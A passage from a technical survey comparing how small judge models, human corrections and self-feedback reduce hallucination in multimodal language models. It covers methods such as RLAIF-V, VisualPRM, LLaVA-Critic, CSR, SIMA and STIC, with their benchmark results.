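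The comparison also favors the student because it had four rounds of training aimed at false claims, while LLaVA-NeXT had none. OmniLMM's hallucination rate fell sharply when it went through the same procedure as its own labeler, so LLaVA-NeXT's would probably fall too. Feedback about false claims can't give a 7-billion-parameter model the knowledge and reasoning of a much larger one. The student's MMStar score rose by only two points and stayed 16 points below LLaVA-NeXT's.

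Yu and colleagues also trained four other models on data that OmniLMM had labeled, and they too hallucinated less. One of them, LLaVA-1.5-13B, has only slightly more parameters than OmniLMM, so it is a poor test of whether a weak model's labels can improve a strong model.

### Letting a small judge choose among a large model's answers

The simplest use of a small judge is best-of-N selection, which leaves the large model unchanged. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge for step-by-step solutions to problems with images, mostly in mathematics. It is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the solution as a whole. The large model writes eight solutions to a problem, the judge averages the step scores of each, and the solution with the highest average becomes the answer.

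When the judge chose among eight attempts by InternVL2.5-78B, an open model nearly ten times the judge's size, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 46.0% to 51.9%. Accuracy rose by 12.1 points on DynaMath but by only 0.7 on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects. DynaMath was scored by worst-case accuracy, which credits a problem only if the model solves every variant of it, so a judge that filters out occasional errors can help a lot there. On MMMU, InternVL2.5-78B may more often lack the knowledge a question needs, which choosing among attempts can't supply.

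Part of such a gain is possible without a judge, by having the model answer eight times and returning the most common answer. VisualPRM raised the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5's average by 8.4 points, 2.4 points more than this kind of voting, so voting alone would have raised it by about 6 points. Testing the 78-billion-parameter model against the same baseline would show how much of its 5.9-point gain came from the judge.

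Wang and colleagues also tried general models as judges, with a prompt but no special training. Choosing at random among eight solutions from the small InternVL2.5 gave 33.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 33.2% when the same model judged the solutions and only 34.2% when the 78-billion-parameter version did, compared with about 41% for VisualPRM. Training the judge mattered much more here than its size. The prompted models approved nearly every step, so most solutions got similar scores.

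A later judge of the same size does far better. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *VRPRM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter process reward model that first writes a short analysis of the whole solution and then marks each step as right or wrong. They repeated the best-of-eight test with both judges on six benchmarks:

| Student | Single answer | Best of 8 with VisualPRM | Best of 8 with VRPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
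| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.9 | 43.0 | 58.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 40.6 | 47.0 | 64.0 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 |

VRPRM improved a 38-billion-parameter model by 23 points, but this may not be a case of a weaker model helping a stronger one. Chen and colleagues built VRPRM on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model about a year newer than InternVL2.5. It may be better at these problems than the models whose solutions it marks, in which case it can work out much of the problem itself and favor the solutions that agree. Being able to solve the problems is not enough, though, because the same Qwen model did worse than random guessing at telling correct steps from incorrect ones before it was trained as a judge. The Qwen model's own accuracy on the six benchmarks would help to show whether it was the weaker model.

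Selection gains like these don't show that the large student model has learned anything, because selection leaves it unchanged. Each question also requires eight answers plus the judge's work, and the judge can only choose among solutions the student wrote. But a selection error affects only one answer, while consistent errors in training labels can teach the student to repeat them.

### Training a large student on a small judge's preferences

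Evidence on training is thinner. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-Critic*, fine-tuned 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision, an open multimodal model, to score answers and explain the scores. They then used these critics as labelers. The student writes five answers to each question, and the critic compares all 20 ordered pairs. Let $a_{ki}$ be the score of answer $i$ relative to answer $k$. The overall reward of answer $i$ is

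$$r_i = \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \neq i} a_{il}$$

The first sum measures how well answer $i$ does against the others, and the second how well the others do against it. Using both orders removes a simple position bias, because a fixed bonus for the second answer would appear four times in each sum and cancel. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards form the preference pair, and the student goes through three rounds of DPO.

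The results cover four tests of open-ended visual conversation, one test of video description, and MMHal-Bench. In the table, "LLaVA-RLHF" refers to the reward model that Sun and colleagues trained on human comparisons in 2023.

| Student | Labeler | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LLaVA-Wilder | WildVision | LiveBench | Video captions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 90.7 | 67.8 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.75 | 3.19 |
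| 7B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B, prompted | 98.6 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.77 | 3.79 |
| 7B | LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 97.5 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| 7B | Critic-7B | 100.3 | 71.6 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| 72B | None | 93.5 | 72.0 | 51.7 | 81.5 | 3.60 | 3.61 |
| 72B | LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 103.2 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 86.2 | 3.85 | 3.67 |
| 72B | Critic-72B | 104.4 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 3.86 | 3.77 |

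The larger student, with 72 billion parameters, learned from a critic of its own size, so the results with the critics don't test weak supervision. The LLaVA-RLHF row is more relevant. Sun and colleagues' models had at most 13 billion parameters, so their reward model was presumably several times smaller than the student, as well as a generation older. Its preferences still improved the student on all six tests, including by 9.7 points on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and 13.5 on WildVision.

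This is probably the best evidence here that training with an older, smaller judge can improve a much larger multimodal model, but it provides little evidence on whether the model perceives images more accurately. A GPT model grades the conversation tests, and it may reward helpful detail and pleasant formatting as well as accuracy. On MMHal-Bench, which tests for hallucination, the student improved by an average of only 0.06 on a six-point scale, or about six points in total over 96 questions. The training questions also came from Sun and colleagues' own dataset, which suited their reward model. Before training, the larger student also scored lower than the smaller one on WildVision and video captions.

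Training the 7-billion-parameter student with Critic-7B raised its LLaVA-Wilder score by 3.8 points, and having the same critic then choose the best of five answers added another 3.2. On LLaVA-in-the-Wild, training added 9.6 points and selection added 1.7.

In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used a small judge to train another model. They replaced the output layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one that produces a numerical score, and trained the model on about 190,000 comparisons. They then used its scores to build preference data for the base model of Skywork R1V2, a multimodal reasoning model. The student's accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose from 69.2% to 73.5%. General models of similar size, with no training as judges, produced smaller gains. The student reached 71.2% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge and 71.8% with InternVL3-8B.

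The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 67.8% on MathVista in the VisualPRM experiments, close to the student's 69.2% before training. The two figures come from different test runs, but they suggest that the judge was the student's peer on this task, whatever the student's size.

CLIP is a much more limited judge than any of these. It converts an image and a text into vectors and measures how closely the two point in the same direction, but it can't answer a question or explain a verdict. One training method, CSR, has the student build its answers sentence by sentence and uses CLIP scores to help calibrate the reward. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, CSR raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild from 63.4 to 71.1, but its MMHal-Bench score rose only from 1.94 to 1.96. The model that Yu and colleagues trained with claim-level checking scored 3.04 on MMHal-Bench in the same comparison,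 though it did worse than the untrained model on several general tests.

A single CLIP similarity score can show that a description fits a picture in general, but it is poorly suited to finding one wrong detail in a long answer. LLaVA also uses a CLIP-type vision encoder itself, so a CLIP-based labeler adds little new visual information.

### Small judges with strong teachers

Most of these judges are small, but their judgment comes from a stronger model, people or an answer key, so they are not weak in the sense used in weak-to-strong generalization.

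LLaVA-Critic's training data has about 113,000 examples. For roughly 73,000 of them, GPT-4o supplied both the score and the reasons. Another 25,000 are pairs that Li and colleagues had collected with GPT-4V's ratings, and about 15,000 come from human preferences or corrections. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for these pairs too. A model trained on LLaVA-Critic-7B's feedback is therefore learning partly from GPT-4o, indirectly.

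Some of the improvement on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, LLaVA-Wilder, WildVision and MMHal-Bench may reflect a better fit to the grader. Xiong and colleagues trained the critics with grading prompts from these four tests, though not with the test questions themselves. The critics learned what GPT-4o rewards under those instructions, and the students then learned to give answers that the critics score highly.

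Skywork-VL Reward's training data includes LLaVA-Critic's examples, the public RLAIF-V data and about 50,000 human comparisons of answers to science and mathematics problems. GPT-4o wrote a replacement when a preferred answer looked poor or barely better than the rejected one.

VisualPRM needs no stronger judge, but it needs problems with known answers. To label a step, an InternVL2.5 model continues the solution from that point 16 times. The label depends on the share of continuations that reach the correct answer:

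$$mc_i = \frac{\text{continuations from step } i \text{ that end correctly}}{\text{all continuations from step } i}$$

A step counts as correct if $mc_i$, the share of continuations from it that succeed, is above zero. If three of 16 continuations succeed, $mc_i \approx 0.19$ and the step gets a positive label. This rule is generous, because a model can recover from an error or guess the right answer, but it uses information unavailable to the judge and the student on a new problem.

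Chen and colleagues started from the same data but applied stricter thresholds. They labeled a step incorrect if the share was at most 0.125 and correct if it was at least 0.75, and did not train on the uncertain labels in between. VRPRM was first trained to imitate analyses written by Kimi-K2.6, another company's model, which had access to the reference answer. The final labels were still estimated from known answers, without anyone inspecting the steps.

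The judges are still useful in practice. An 8-billion-parameter judge takes little compute to run, and the VisualPRM results show that a small network can judge well enough to help a model nearly ten times its size. A developer can also train a judge on problems with known answers and hope that it generalizes to problems without them. But where no stronger model, answer key or reliable human label exists, these recipes offer no way to train the judge. The experiments therefore show that a small model can pass on good supervision, but they leave open how much a large model can learn from poor supervision.

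### Measuring how much of the gap weak labels close

Burns and colleagues' performance gap recovered (PGR) addresses that second question, but it measures progress from the weak supervisor's score. For preference training it helps to add a second ratio, which starts from the student's own score before training, $S_0$. If the student reaches $S$ with weak labels and would reach $C$ with correct ones, this ratio is

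$$\text{share of the training gain} = \frac{S - S_0}{C - S_0}$$

Suppose the labeler scores 60, the student starts at 70 and reaches 74 with weak labels, and correct labels would have taken it to 80. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then $(74 - 60)/(80 - 60) = 0.7$. But the student would have had a PGR of 0.5 with no training on these labels, because it started ahead of the labeler. The weak labels gave it only $4/10 = 0.4$ of the improvement that correct labels would have. A multimodal student has usually been trained extensively before it receives any feedback, so this second ratio is often more informative.

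The RLAIF-V experiment includes the labeler's scores and the student's scores before and after training, but it has no student trained on the same answer pairs with correct labels. The labeler also scored well above the student before training, so even with that comparison, the experiment would not show whether a weaker model's feedback can improve a stronger one.

Xiong and colleagues' results for the 72-billion-parameter student give a rough estimate of the second ratio if Critic-72B's judgments replace correct labels. The LLaVA-RLHF reward model produced 67% to 96% of Critic-72B's gain on the four conversation tests and video captioning, but only 38% on MMHal-Bench. The MMHal-Bench figure compares two very small gains, and Critic-72B is itself an imperfect judge, so these percentages are best treated as rough guesses that are probably high. Still, they suggest that a weak judge's feedback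 improves general answer quality more easily than visual accuracy.

VisualPRM's materials would suit a true weak-to-strong test because the problems have known answers. Researchers could train InternVL2.5-78B on pairs that a small judge labeled, then repeat the training with the same pairs labeled from the answer key. The small judge would have to come from ordinary pretraining or from limited, imperfect labels, without learning from that key. The small model's accuracy on the same problems would be the weak supervisor's score.

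Selection also has a ceiling, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the $N$ answers is correct. Chen and colleagues plot this ceiling for InternVL2.5-8B, so readers can see how far a judge falls short of it. The ceiling applies only to selection, and a student that learned from the same choices could do better or worse.

### Cleaner experiments with text

Researchers working on text have come closer to the right design. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used a public dataset of about 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers labeled with human preferences. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on part of the data and had it label the rest. They then trained larger OPT models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on those labels. For comparison, they trained copies of these models on the human labels for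 the same pairs.

The tiny labeler agreed with people on only 60.6% of the pairs. Yet models trained on its labels matched or beat those trained on human labels when a separate large reward model graded their answers. When GPT-4 compared the two groups' answers, neither group was clearly better. Replacing the labeler with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter one or GPT-4 made little difference. GPT-4 worked only from a prompt, so this result fits the VisualPRM finding that prompted general models did worse than a small specialist.

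Tao and Li attribute this partly to poor human labels. Where the weak model and the annotators disagreed, the grading model agreed with the weak model 44.3% of the time. On this view, Burns and colleagues found a larger loss from weak supervision in preference prediction partly because they measured agreement with noisy human choices, while Tao and Li graded the student models' answers.

In another experiment, they trained a student only on pairs where the weak label contradicted the human one. The grading model also scored the preferred answers in these pairs slightly lower, on average, than the rejected ones. The student's reward still rose by 1.79 points over the original model, compared with 2.61 for the full set of weak labels, so labels that were wrong on average gave more than two-thirds of the improvement. Much of the gain may come from simply learning how a chatbot replies rather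 than from accurate labels, because the procedure began by fine-tuning the student to imitate the preferred answers. A test in which wrong labels produce large gains can make a weak labeler look better than it is.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tried to get more from the same kind of labeler by trusting it selectively. Their labeler gives each answer a numerical score. If the preferred answer $y^+$ scores $m$ points more than the other, the pair gets the weight

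$$C = 2\left(\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

in the student's loss, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. Two answers with equal scores get a weight of 0, so the pair has no effect. A margin of 1 gives 0.46 and a margin of 3 gives 0.91. The idea came from a simpler experiment, in which training on only the 30% most confident labels often worked better than training on all of them.

A student trained on human labels for 20% of the data and weighted weak labels for the rest did slightly better than one trained only on human labels (70.3% against 69.7%). These figures are the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained student's answer higher than that of the fine-tuned model it started from.

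The advantage of weighted weak labels over human labels shrank as the Qwen students grew. With a 0.5-billion-parameter labeler, it was 9.9 points for a student with 1.5 billion parameters, 7.3 for 3 billion, 4.1 for 7 billion and 1.8 for 14 billion. Afzali and colleagues point out that larger models start out stronger and have less room to improve. The OPT students show no such steady trend, and each result comes from a single run. Still, the Qwen results suggest that the method may help less when the gap between labeler and student is much larger.

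The groups' scores may also not be directly comparable. Students in the human-label group were first fine-tuned on answers that people preferred, while the others were first fine-tuned on answers that the weak model preferred. If each student is scored against its own starting version, the human-label group has a different and possibly stronger baseline. Comparing the students' final answers directly would be more convincing.

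In these studies, labelers choose which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful, and often either choice is defensible. In visual tasks, a claim about an image is usually true or false, so fewer of a weak labeler's errors can be attributed to noise in human preferences, and its systematic errors matter more.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical account of why such errors set a limit. In their simplified model, a vector $w$ represents the student and $v_*$ the concept it should learn. The student follows the gradient of its loss on the weak labels, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}$. Near the correct solution, they prove that

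$$\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \;\ge\; \mu \lVert w - v_* \rVert^2 - \phi \lVert w - v_* \rVert$$

A positive left side means that the average training step points toward the truth. The constant $\mu$ measures how strongly the task pulls the student in that direction, and $\phi$ bounds how much the supervisor's bias can pull it away. The right side is positive when the student is more than $\phi/\mu$ from the truth. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.1$, for example, the guarantee holds only at distances greater than 0.2. A student can therefore get closer to the truth than a supervisor that is 0.4 away, but once it is within 0.2, more labels of the same kind won't guarantee further progress.

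The result also requires the student to start reasonably close to the right solution. In this setting, a randomly initialized model fails even with correct labels. Yao and colleagues tested hundreds of intermediate pretraining checkpoints from two families of language models and found that students began to outperform weak supervisors only after enough pretraining.

Random mistakes largely average out of $\phi$, but consistent ones remain. If the same holds for images, a labeler that sometimes miscounts chairs may do little harm over thousands of pairs. One that always misreads a blurred sign in the same way would keep biasing its student toward that misreading, however capable the student is.

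## What happens when a model judges its own answers?

When a model labels its own answers, the labeler and the student are the same model, so the labeler has no advantage in size, training or vision encoder. It will probably misread whatever the student consistently misreads. Self-feedback has still reduced hallucination in several multimodal models, in one case by more than three quarters.

### Why self-feedback can help at all

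The argument against having a model judge its own answers is that it uses the same weights and image features for both tasks, so judging adds no new information about the picture. If the vision encoder has reduced a distant street sign to a blur, the model can't read the sign any better when judging than when answering.

Khayatan and colleagues' tests suggest that a model can have the information it needs and still fail to use it. In a long description, each sentence depends on the earlier sentences as well as the image. A separate question about one object removes most of that context, so checking a short claim is often easier than writing a long description.

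Sampling also matters because it shows where the model's descriptions are inconsistent. Suppose the model adds a nonexistent bench to 30% of its descriptions of a park. Two random descriptions then differ on the bench $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time. If the model answers "no" when asked about the bench, training on those pairs teaches it to leave the bench out. If the bench appears in 98% of descriptions, only about 4% of pairs differ, and if it appears in all of them, none do. If the model answers "yes" when asked, the two descriptions tie on this point and training doesn't remove the bench. Self-feedback can therefore make a model's long answers more consistent with its short ones, but it can't correct an error that appears in both.

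### OmniLMM as its own labeler

Yu and colleagues tested this by training a copy of OmniLMM, the student, for four rounds while the original OmniLMM checked its answers claim by claim. For the fourth column of the table, the trained student wrote 16 answers to each question, and the researchers chose one using a score calculated from the student's own probabilities.

| Measure | Before | After self-feedback | After, best of 16 | GPT-4V |
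|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses (lower is better) | 19.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| Object HalBench, mentions (lower is better) | 10.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| MHumanEval, hallucinated answers (lower is better) | 52.7 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 45.9 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers (lower is better) | 36.5 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| MMHal-Bench, score out of 6 | 3.06 | 3.15 | 3.44 | 3.49 |
| AMBER, accuracy | 86.5 | 88.0 | – | 83.4 |
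| AMBER, F1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | – | 87.4 |
| MMStar | 39.7 | 40.9 | – | 50.4 |

The improvement is largest for invented objects in long descriptions. Human judges also found hallucinations in fewer MHumanEval answers, 52 out of 146, down from 77. On MMHal-Bench, the number of answers with a hallucination fell only from 35 to 31 out of 96.

The gains on AMBER and MMStar are much smaller. AMBER's yes-or-no questions closely resemble the ones the labeler answers during training, and OmniLMM already got 86.5% of them right. If the student mostly learned to write what it could already verify, it would gain little on these questions and much more in its descriptions, which matches the results. The MMStar gain is about 18 questions out of 1,500, so there is little sign of new general ability.

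The experiment still used some outside help. A text model split the answers into claims, and people chose the prompts and decided that false claims should count against an answer. But none of this gave the labeler information about what was in a picture, so the experiment is the best evidence here that a multimodal model can reduce its own hallucinations without a labeler that perceives more than it does.

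### The trained student as a scorer

DPO has a useful by-product, which is that the trained student can score new answers. For an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, the score is the log-ratio from DPO's reward formula, which splits into one term per token:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

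where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $t$. A high score means that training made the answer more likely than it used to be. That is different from the answer simply being likely, which may only reflect common phrases. When Yu and colleagues used the score to choose among other models' answers, it reduced hallucination significantly more than choosing by ordinary likelihood did.

The sum tends to favor short answers. DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, and if the typical token has become slightly less likely, every extra token subtracts from the score. Suppose one answer has 20 tokens with an average log-ratio of $-0.02$, and another has 60 tokens with an average of $-0.01$. Their sums are $-0.4$ and $-0.6$, so the short answer wins even though training lowered its typical token more. Yu and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the length:

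$$\bar r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In a test of the correction, the trained OmniLMM chose among 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its chosen answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples without the correction and 3.9 words longer with it.

When OmniLMM chose among its own answers, its hallucination rate on MHumanEval fell by another six points. The benefit for overall quality is less clear. On RefoMB's 261 test questions, selection raised OmniLMM's win rate against GPT-4V on trustworthiness from 54.8% to 56.9%, but its overall win rate fell from 25.9% to 25.2%. The scorer learned only from counts of false claims, so it has little basis for recognizing a helpful answer.

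### Where other methods get outside help

CSR, short for Calibrated Self-Rewarding, gets its outside help from CLIP. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, give each candidate $s$ for the next sentence of an answer the reward

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1 - \lambda) R_T(s)$$

$R_T$ is the probability that the student assigns to the sentence. $R_I$ is 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the sentence and the image, or zero if the similarity is negative. The search continues from both the best and the worst sentences. The complete answers with the highest and lowest total rewards form a preference pair for DPO.

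Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9. Taken literally, the formula then depends almost entirely on CLIP's score, $R_I$, which ranges up to 100, because the student's own score, $R_T$, is a probability and can contribute at most 0.1. Yet the student's score mattered. Across all their benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 66.6 before training, 67.5 with CLIP's score alone, 68.5 with its own score alone and 72.4 with both. The implementation presumably puts the two scores on more similar scales.

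They also tried self-feedback without CLIP, by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B to pick the better of two of its own answers. The share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 48.8% to 24.0%, close to CSR's 21.0%. But the score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild fell from 63.4 to 61.2, while CSR raised it to 71.1. The reduction in absent objects is much better than the result Yu and colleagues got from judging whole answers with LLaVA-NeXT. The prompts, data and tests all differ, so the reason is unclear.

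In SIMA, the model judges its own answers with outside help from a reference answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*, took 17,000 prompts from LLaVA's own training data. For each prompt, the model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely token and another by random sampling. It then picks the better one, using a judging prompt that contains the dataset's reference answer, two worked examples and three criteria: the accuracy of objects, relationships and attributes.

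LLaVA-1.5-7B's choices matched the researchers' own on 89.8% of 500 pairs with the criteria and 78.2% without them. The researchers preferred the second answer in 317 of the pairs, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them 63% of the time. Training with the full prompt reduced the share of descriptions mentioning an object not in the image from 50.8% to 40.9% and raised the MMHal-Bench score from 2.04 to 2.30.

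SIMA's judge mostly compares texts. The references are imperfect because GPT-4 wrote them without access to the images, but they were more useful for judging than for imitation. When Wang, Chen and colleagues used the reference as the preferred answer and the student's answer as the rejected one, the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell only to 47.3%.

STIC, the method in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), needs no judge because it makes one answer worse on purpose. The student describes an image in response to a careful, step-by-step prompt, and this description becomes the preferred answer. To produce the rejected answer, the student either gets a prompt that invites it to imagine objects or describes a low-resolution or color-distorted copy of the image. In one example, a skier's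 blue and yellow jacket becomes purple.

STIC gets outside help from the image distortions and the prompts. GPT-4 drafted the prompts, and people filtered the careful ones. This stage uses 6,000 unlabeled photographs. STIC then fine-tunes the student on 5,000 labeled examples from its earlier training, adding the student's own description of the image to each prompt.

Training raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's average on seven general benchmarks from 54.7 to 58.7. About one point of this gain came from having the trained model describe each image before answering, a step that lowered the original model's average by 2.3 points. On LLaVA-in-the-Wild, the full method raised the score from 77.3 to 79.2, but training without the deliberately bad answers lowered it to 76.7. Using 12,000 photographs instead of 6,000 increased the full method's gain on this test from 1.9 points to 3.1.

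None of the seven benchmarks focuses on hallucination, so these results provide little evidence about whether STIC makes descriptions more truthful. Nobody checks the preferred descriptions for errors. With DPO alone, an error that appears in both answers would have little effect on training, but STIC adds a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, including any mistakes in it.

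### Agreement instead of known answers

Newer systems apply self-feedback mainly to problems with short answers, often in mathematics. A model can attempt such a problem several times and treat agreement among its attempts as evidence that an answer is right. *When Models Judge Themselves* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these systems, all based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scores are averages over five tests of mathematics and logic with images. Before self-feedback training, the model scored 34.6. Ranges cover results from different training datasets.

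| System | Source of the reward | What comes from outside | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPT | Agreement with the most common answer | Existing problems | 35.4–36.1 |
| EvoLMM | The model writes questions about images and answers them, and consistent answers earn a reward | Images | 35.2 |
| Vision-Zero | A game based on the differences between an image and an edited copy | Image pairs with known edits | 36.6–36.7 |
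| Wu and colleagues | Frequency of the answer, adjusted by a frozen copy of the model | Existing problems and a scoring prompt | 37.0–37.9 |

*EvoLMM* (2025) reports gains of up to about 3% on tests such as ChartQA and MathVista. VisPlay, which Wu and colleagues describe but do not test, also splits one model into a questioner and a reasoner, and adds a reward for diverse questions. Vision-Zero has the most reliable external signal of these systems, because whoever edits an image knows what changed.

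Wu and colleagues' own method starts with eight attempts at each problem. A frozen copy of the original model scores each attempt from 0 to 1 for correctness, reasoning and use of the image. If $\hat p(a_i)$ is the share of attempts that reach the same answer as attempt $i$, and $s_i$ is the judge's score, the reward is

$$R_i = \hat p(a_i)\, g(s_i), \qquad g(s) = 1 + 0.2\,\sigma(s - 0.95) - 0.2\,\sigma(0.40 - s)$$

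minus a penalty if the format is wrong. The student then learns through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several attempts at the same problem.

With these constants, $g$ ranges only from about 0.94 to 1.03, so the judge has little effect on the vote. If five attempts answer 12 and three answer 15, their rewards before adjustment are 0.625 and 0.375. Even if the judge gives the first group 0 and the second group 1, the majority answer still has the higher reward, 0.585 to 0.387. The judge can only break ties or rank solutions that reach the same answer.

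Adding the judge apparently helped. Answer frequency alone raised the average score on MathVision and DynaMath from 22.7 to 22.9, while adding the judge raised it to 26.9. A further change to how GRPO compares the attempts brought it to 27.6. When Wu and colleagues trained on the geometry dataset Geometry3K, their method averaged 37.9 across five tests, about the same as the 37.7 from reinforcement learning with the correct answers. On the other two datasets, training with correct answers did slightly better.

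Counting identical answers works when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. But two descriptions of a photograph almost never match word for word, so these results do not apply directly to hallucination in free-form text.

### Learning to judge can improve answers

Judging and answering draw on some of the same skills. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only to judge. For each of 40,000 pairs of answers, the model reasoned about which was better and gave a verdict. The reward was 90% for matching the existing label and 10% for following the output format. This training better equips the model to judge its own answers, though it is not self-feedback because the labels came from people and GPT models.

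The model also became better at answering questions, though the training never rewarded this. To see how much of the improvement came from reasoning before answering, Wang, Li and colleagues trained another copy and rewarded it only for following that format.

| Group of benchmarks | Original model | Format reward only | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and general questions | 58.6 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
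| Reasoning about images | 42.1 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Charts and diagrams | 73.3 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Reasoning about video | 46.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Judging other models' answers | 61.3 | 62.6 | 68.1 |

The format accounts for nearly half of the gain in both kinds of reasoning, but it slightly reduced performance on perception and charts, so the gains there must come from the preference labels. The labels probably help because many pairs differ in what they claim about an image, and choosing between them requires looking at it closely. The training method also matters, since the model's overall average fell slightly below the original model's when it learned from the same pairs by imitating GPT's written explanations.

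LLaVA-Critic-R1 can also choose among its own answers. It writes 128 answers to a question and compares them in pairs, with the winners advancing until one is left, which takes 127 comparisons. On MathVision, this raised accuracy from 30.6% to 44.1%. Taking the most common answer gave 32.9%, and using the original Qwen model as the judge gave 34.7%, so most of the benefit came from training the model to judge.

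Even so, at least one of the 128 answers was correct for 97.7% of the MathVision problems. Lucky guesses among so many attempts somewhat inflate that ceiling, but the model clearly fails to identify many of its own correct answers.

### Most of the gain comes early

Zhou and colleagues ran CSR for five rounds, which shows most clearly how self-feedback develops. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MM-Vet is a general test that combines several visual skills.

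| Round | CHAIR, descriptions with an absent object (lower is better) | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | MM-Vet | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 30.5 | 85.9 |
| 1 | 26.6 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 70.4 | 33.7 | 86.8 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 71.1 | 33.9 | 87.0 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 71.0 | 33.9 | 87.1 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 71.3 | 33.8 | 87.2 |

The first round produced almost three quarters of the total reduction in CHAIR. CHAIR kept falling slowly after that, while the other scores barely changed after the third round. For the 13-billion-parameter version, CHAIR also stopped improving after the third round, at about 28%.

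The student's gains are more likely to level off because its answers become too alike for the judge to find useful differences than because it has learned all it can from its prompts. In CSR, the average CLIP scores of preferred and rejected answers moved closer together over the rounds. CSR also uses the same 13,000 or so prompts in every round, but Wang, Chen and colleagues drew a fresh set for each round of SIMA with LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the average still leveled off in the third.

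Training a model on its own judgments can make it less accurate, rather than just stop it improving. If a model gives a particular wrong answer in 40% of its attempts and the right one in 35%, a majority vote will usually reward the wrong one, and training will make it more common. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training by majority vote reduced Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on MathVision from 12.8% to 9.6%, presumably because such a weak model's most common answer is usually wrong. Even the much stronger Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 53.0% to 51.7%. Wu and colleagues' own method improved both models, but they show a case in which it fails in the same way because the frozen judge also gives the common wrong answer a high score.

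Wu and colleagues also measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved a problem at least once in ten attempts:

| Training | MathVision | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 48% |
| Reinforcement learning with correct answers | 63% | 43% |
| Majority vote | 58% | 37% |
| Answer frequency and frozen judge | 64% | 43% |

Every kind of training in the table made the model more likely to be correct on its first attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve within ten attempts. This fits the argument that self-feedback adds no new information. The model more often gives answers it could already find, and loses some of the rarer correct ones. Training with correct answers had a similar effect, so this loss isn't unique to self-feedback, but it was considerably worse with majority voting.

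To get past a plateau, Wu and colleagues suggest that future work update the judge along with the student, since a frozen judge's ability limits how far the student can go. This may be difficult because a student that gets better at answering can become a worse judge. In the LLaVA-Critic-R1 experiments, Wang, Li and colleagues trained their judge further on ordinary questions with known answers, and its average on the two judging benchmarks fell from 68.1 to 62.9. Longer training as a judge also hurt the model's ability to answer questions, which peaked at around step 350 of 400 and then began to decline. Replacing the old judge with the latest student could therefore make the labels less accurate from one round to the next.

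## Are human corrections better than model feedback?

In the most direct comparison so far, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated nearly three times as often after training on human corrections as after training on another model's labels for the same prompts. This is unexpected, because people can usually see what is in a photograph better than a 7-billion-parameter model can. But the people had corrected other models' answers, while the labeling model judged LLaVA-1.5-7B's own, and that difference probably explains much of the gap.

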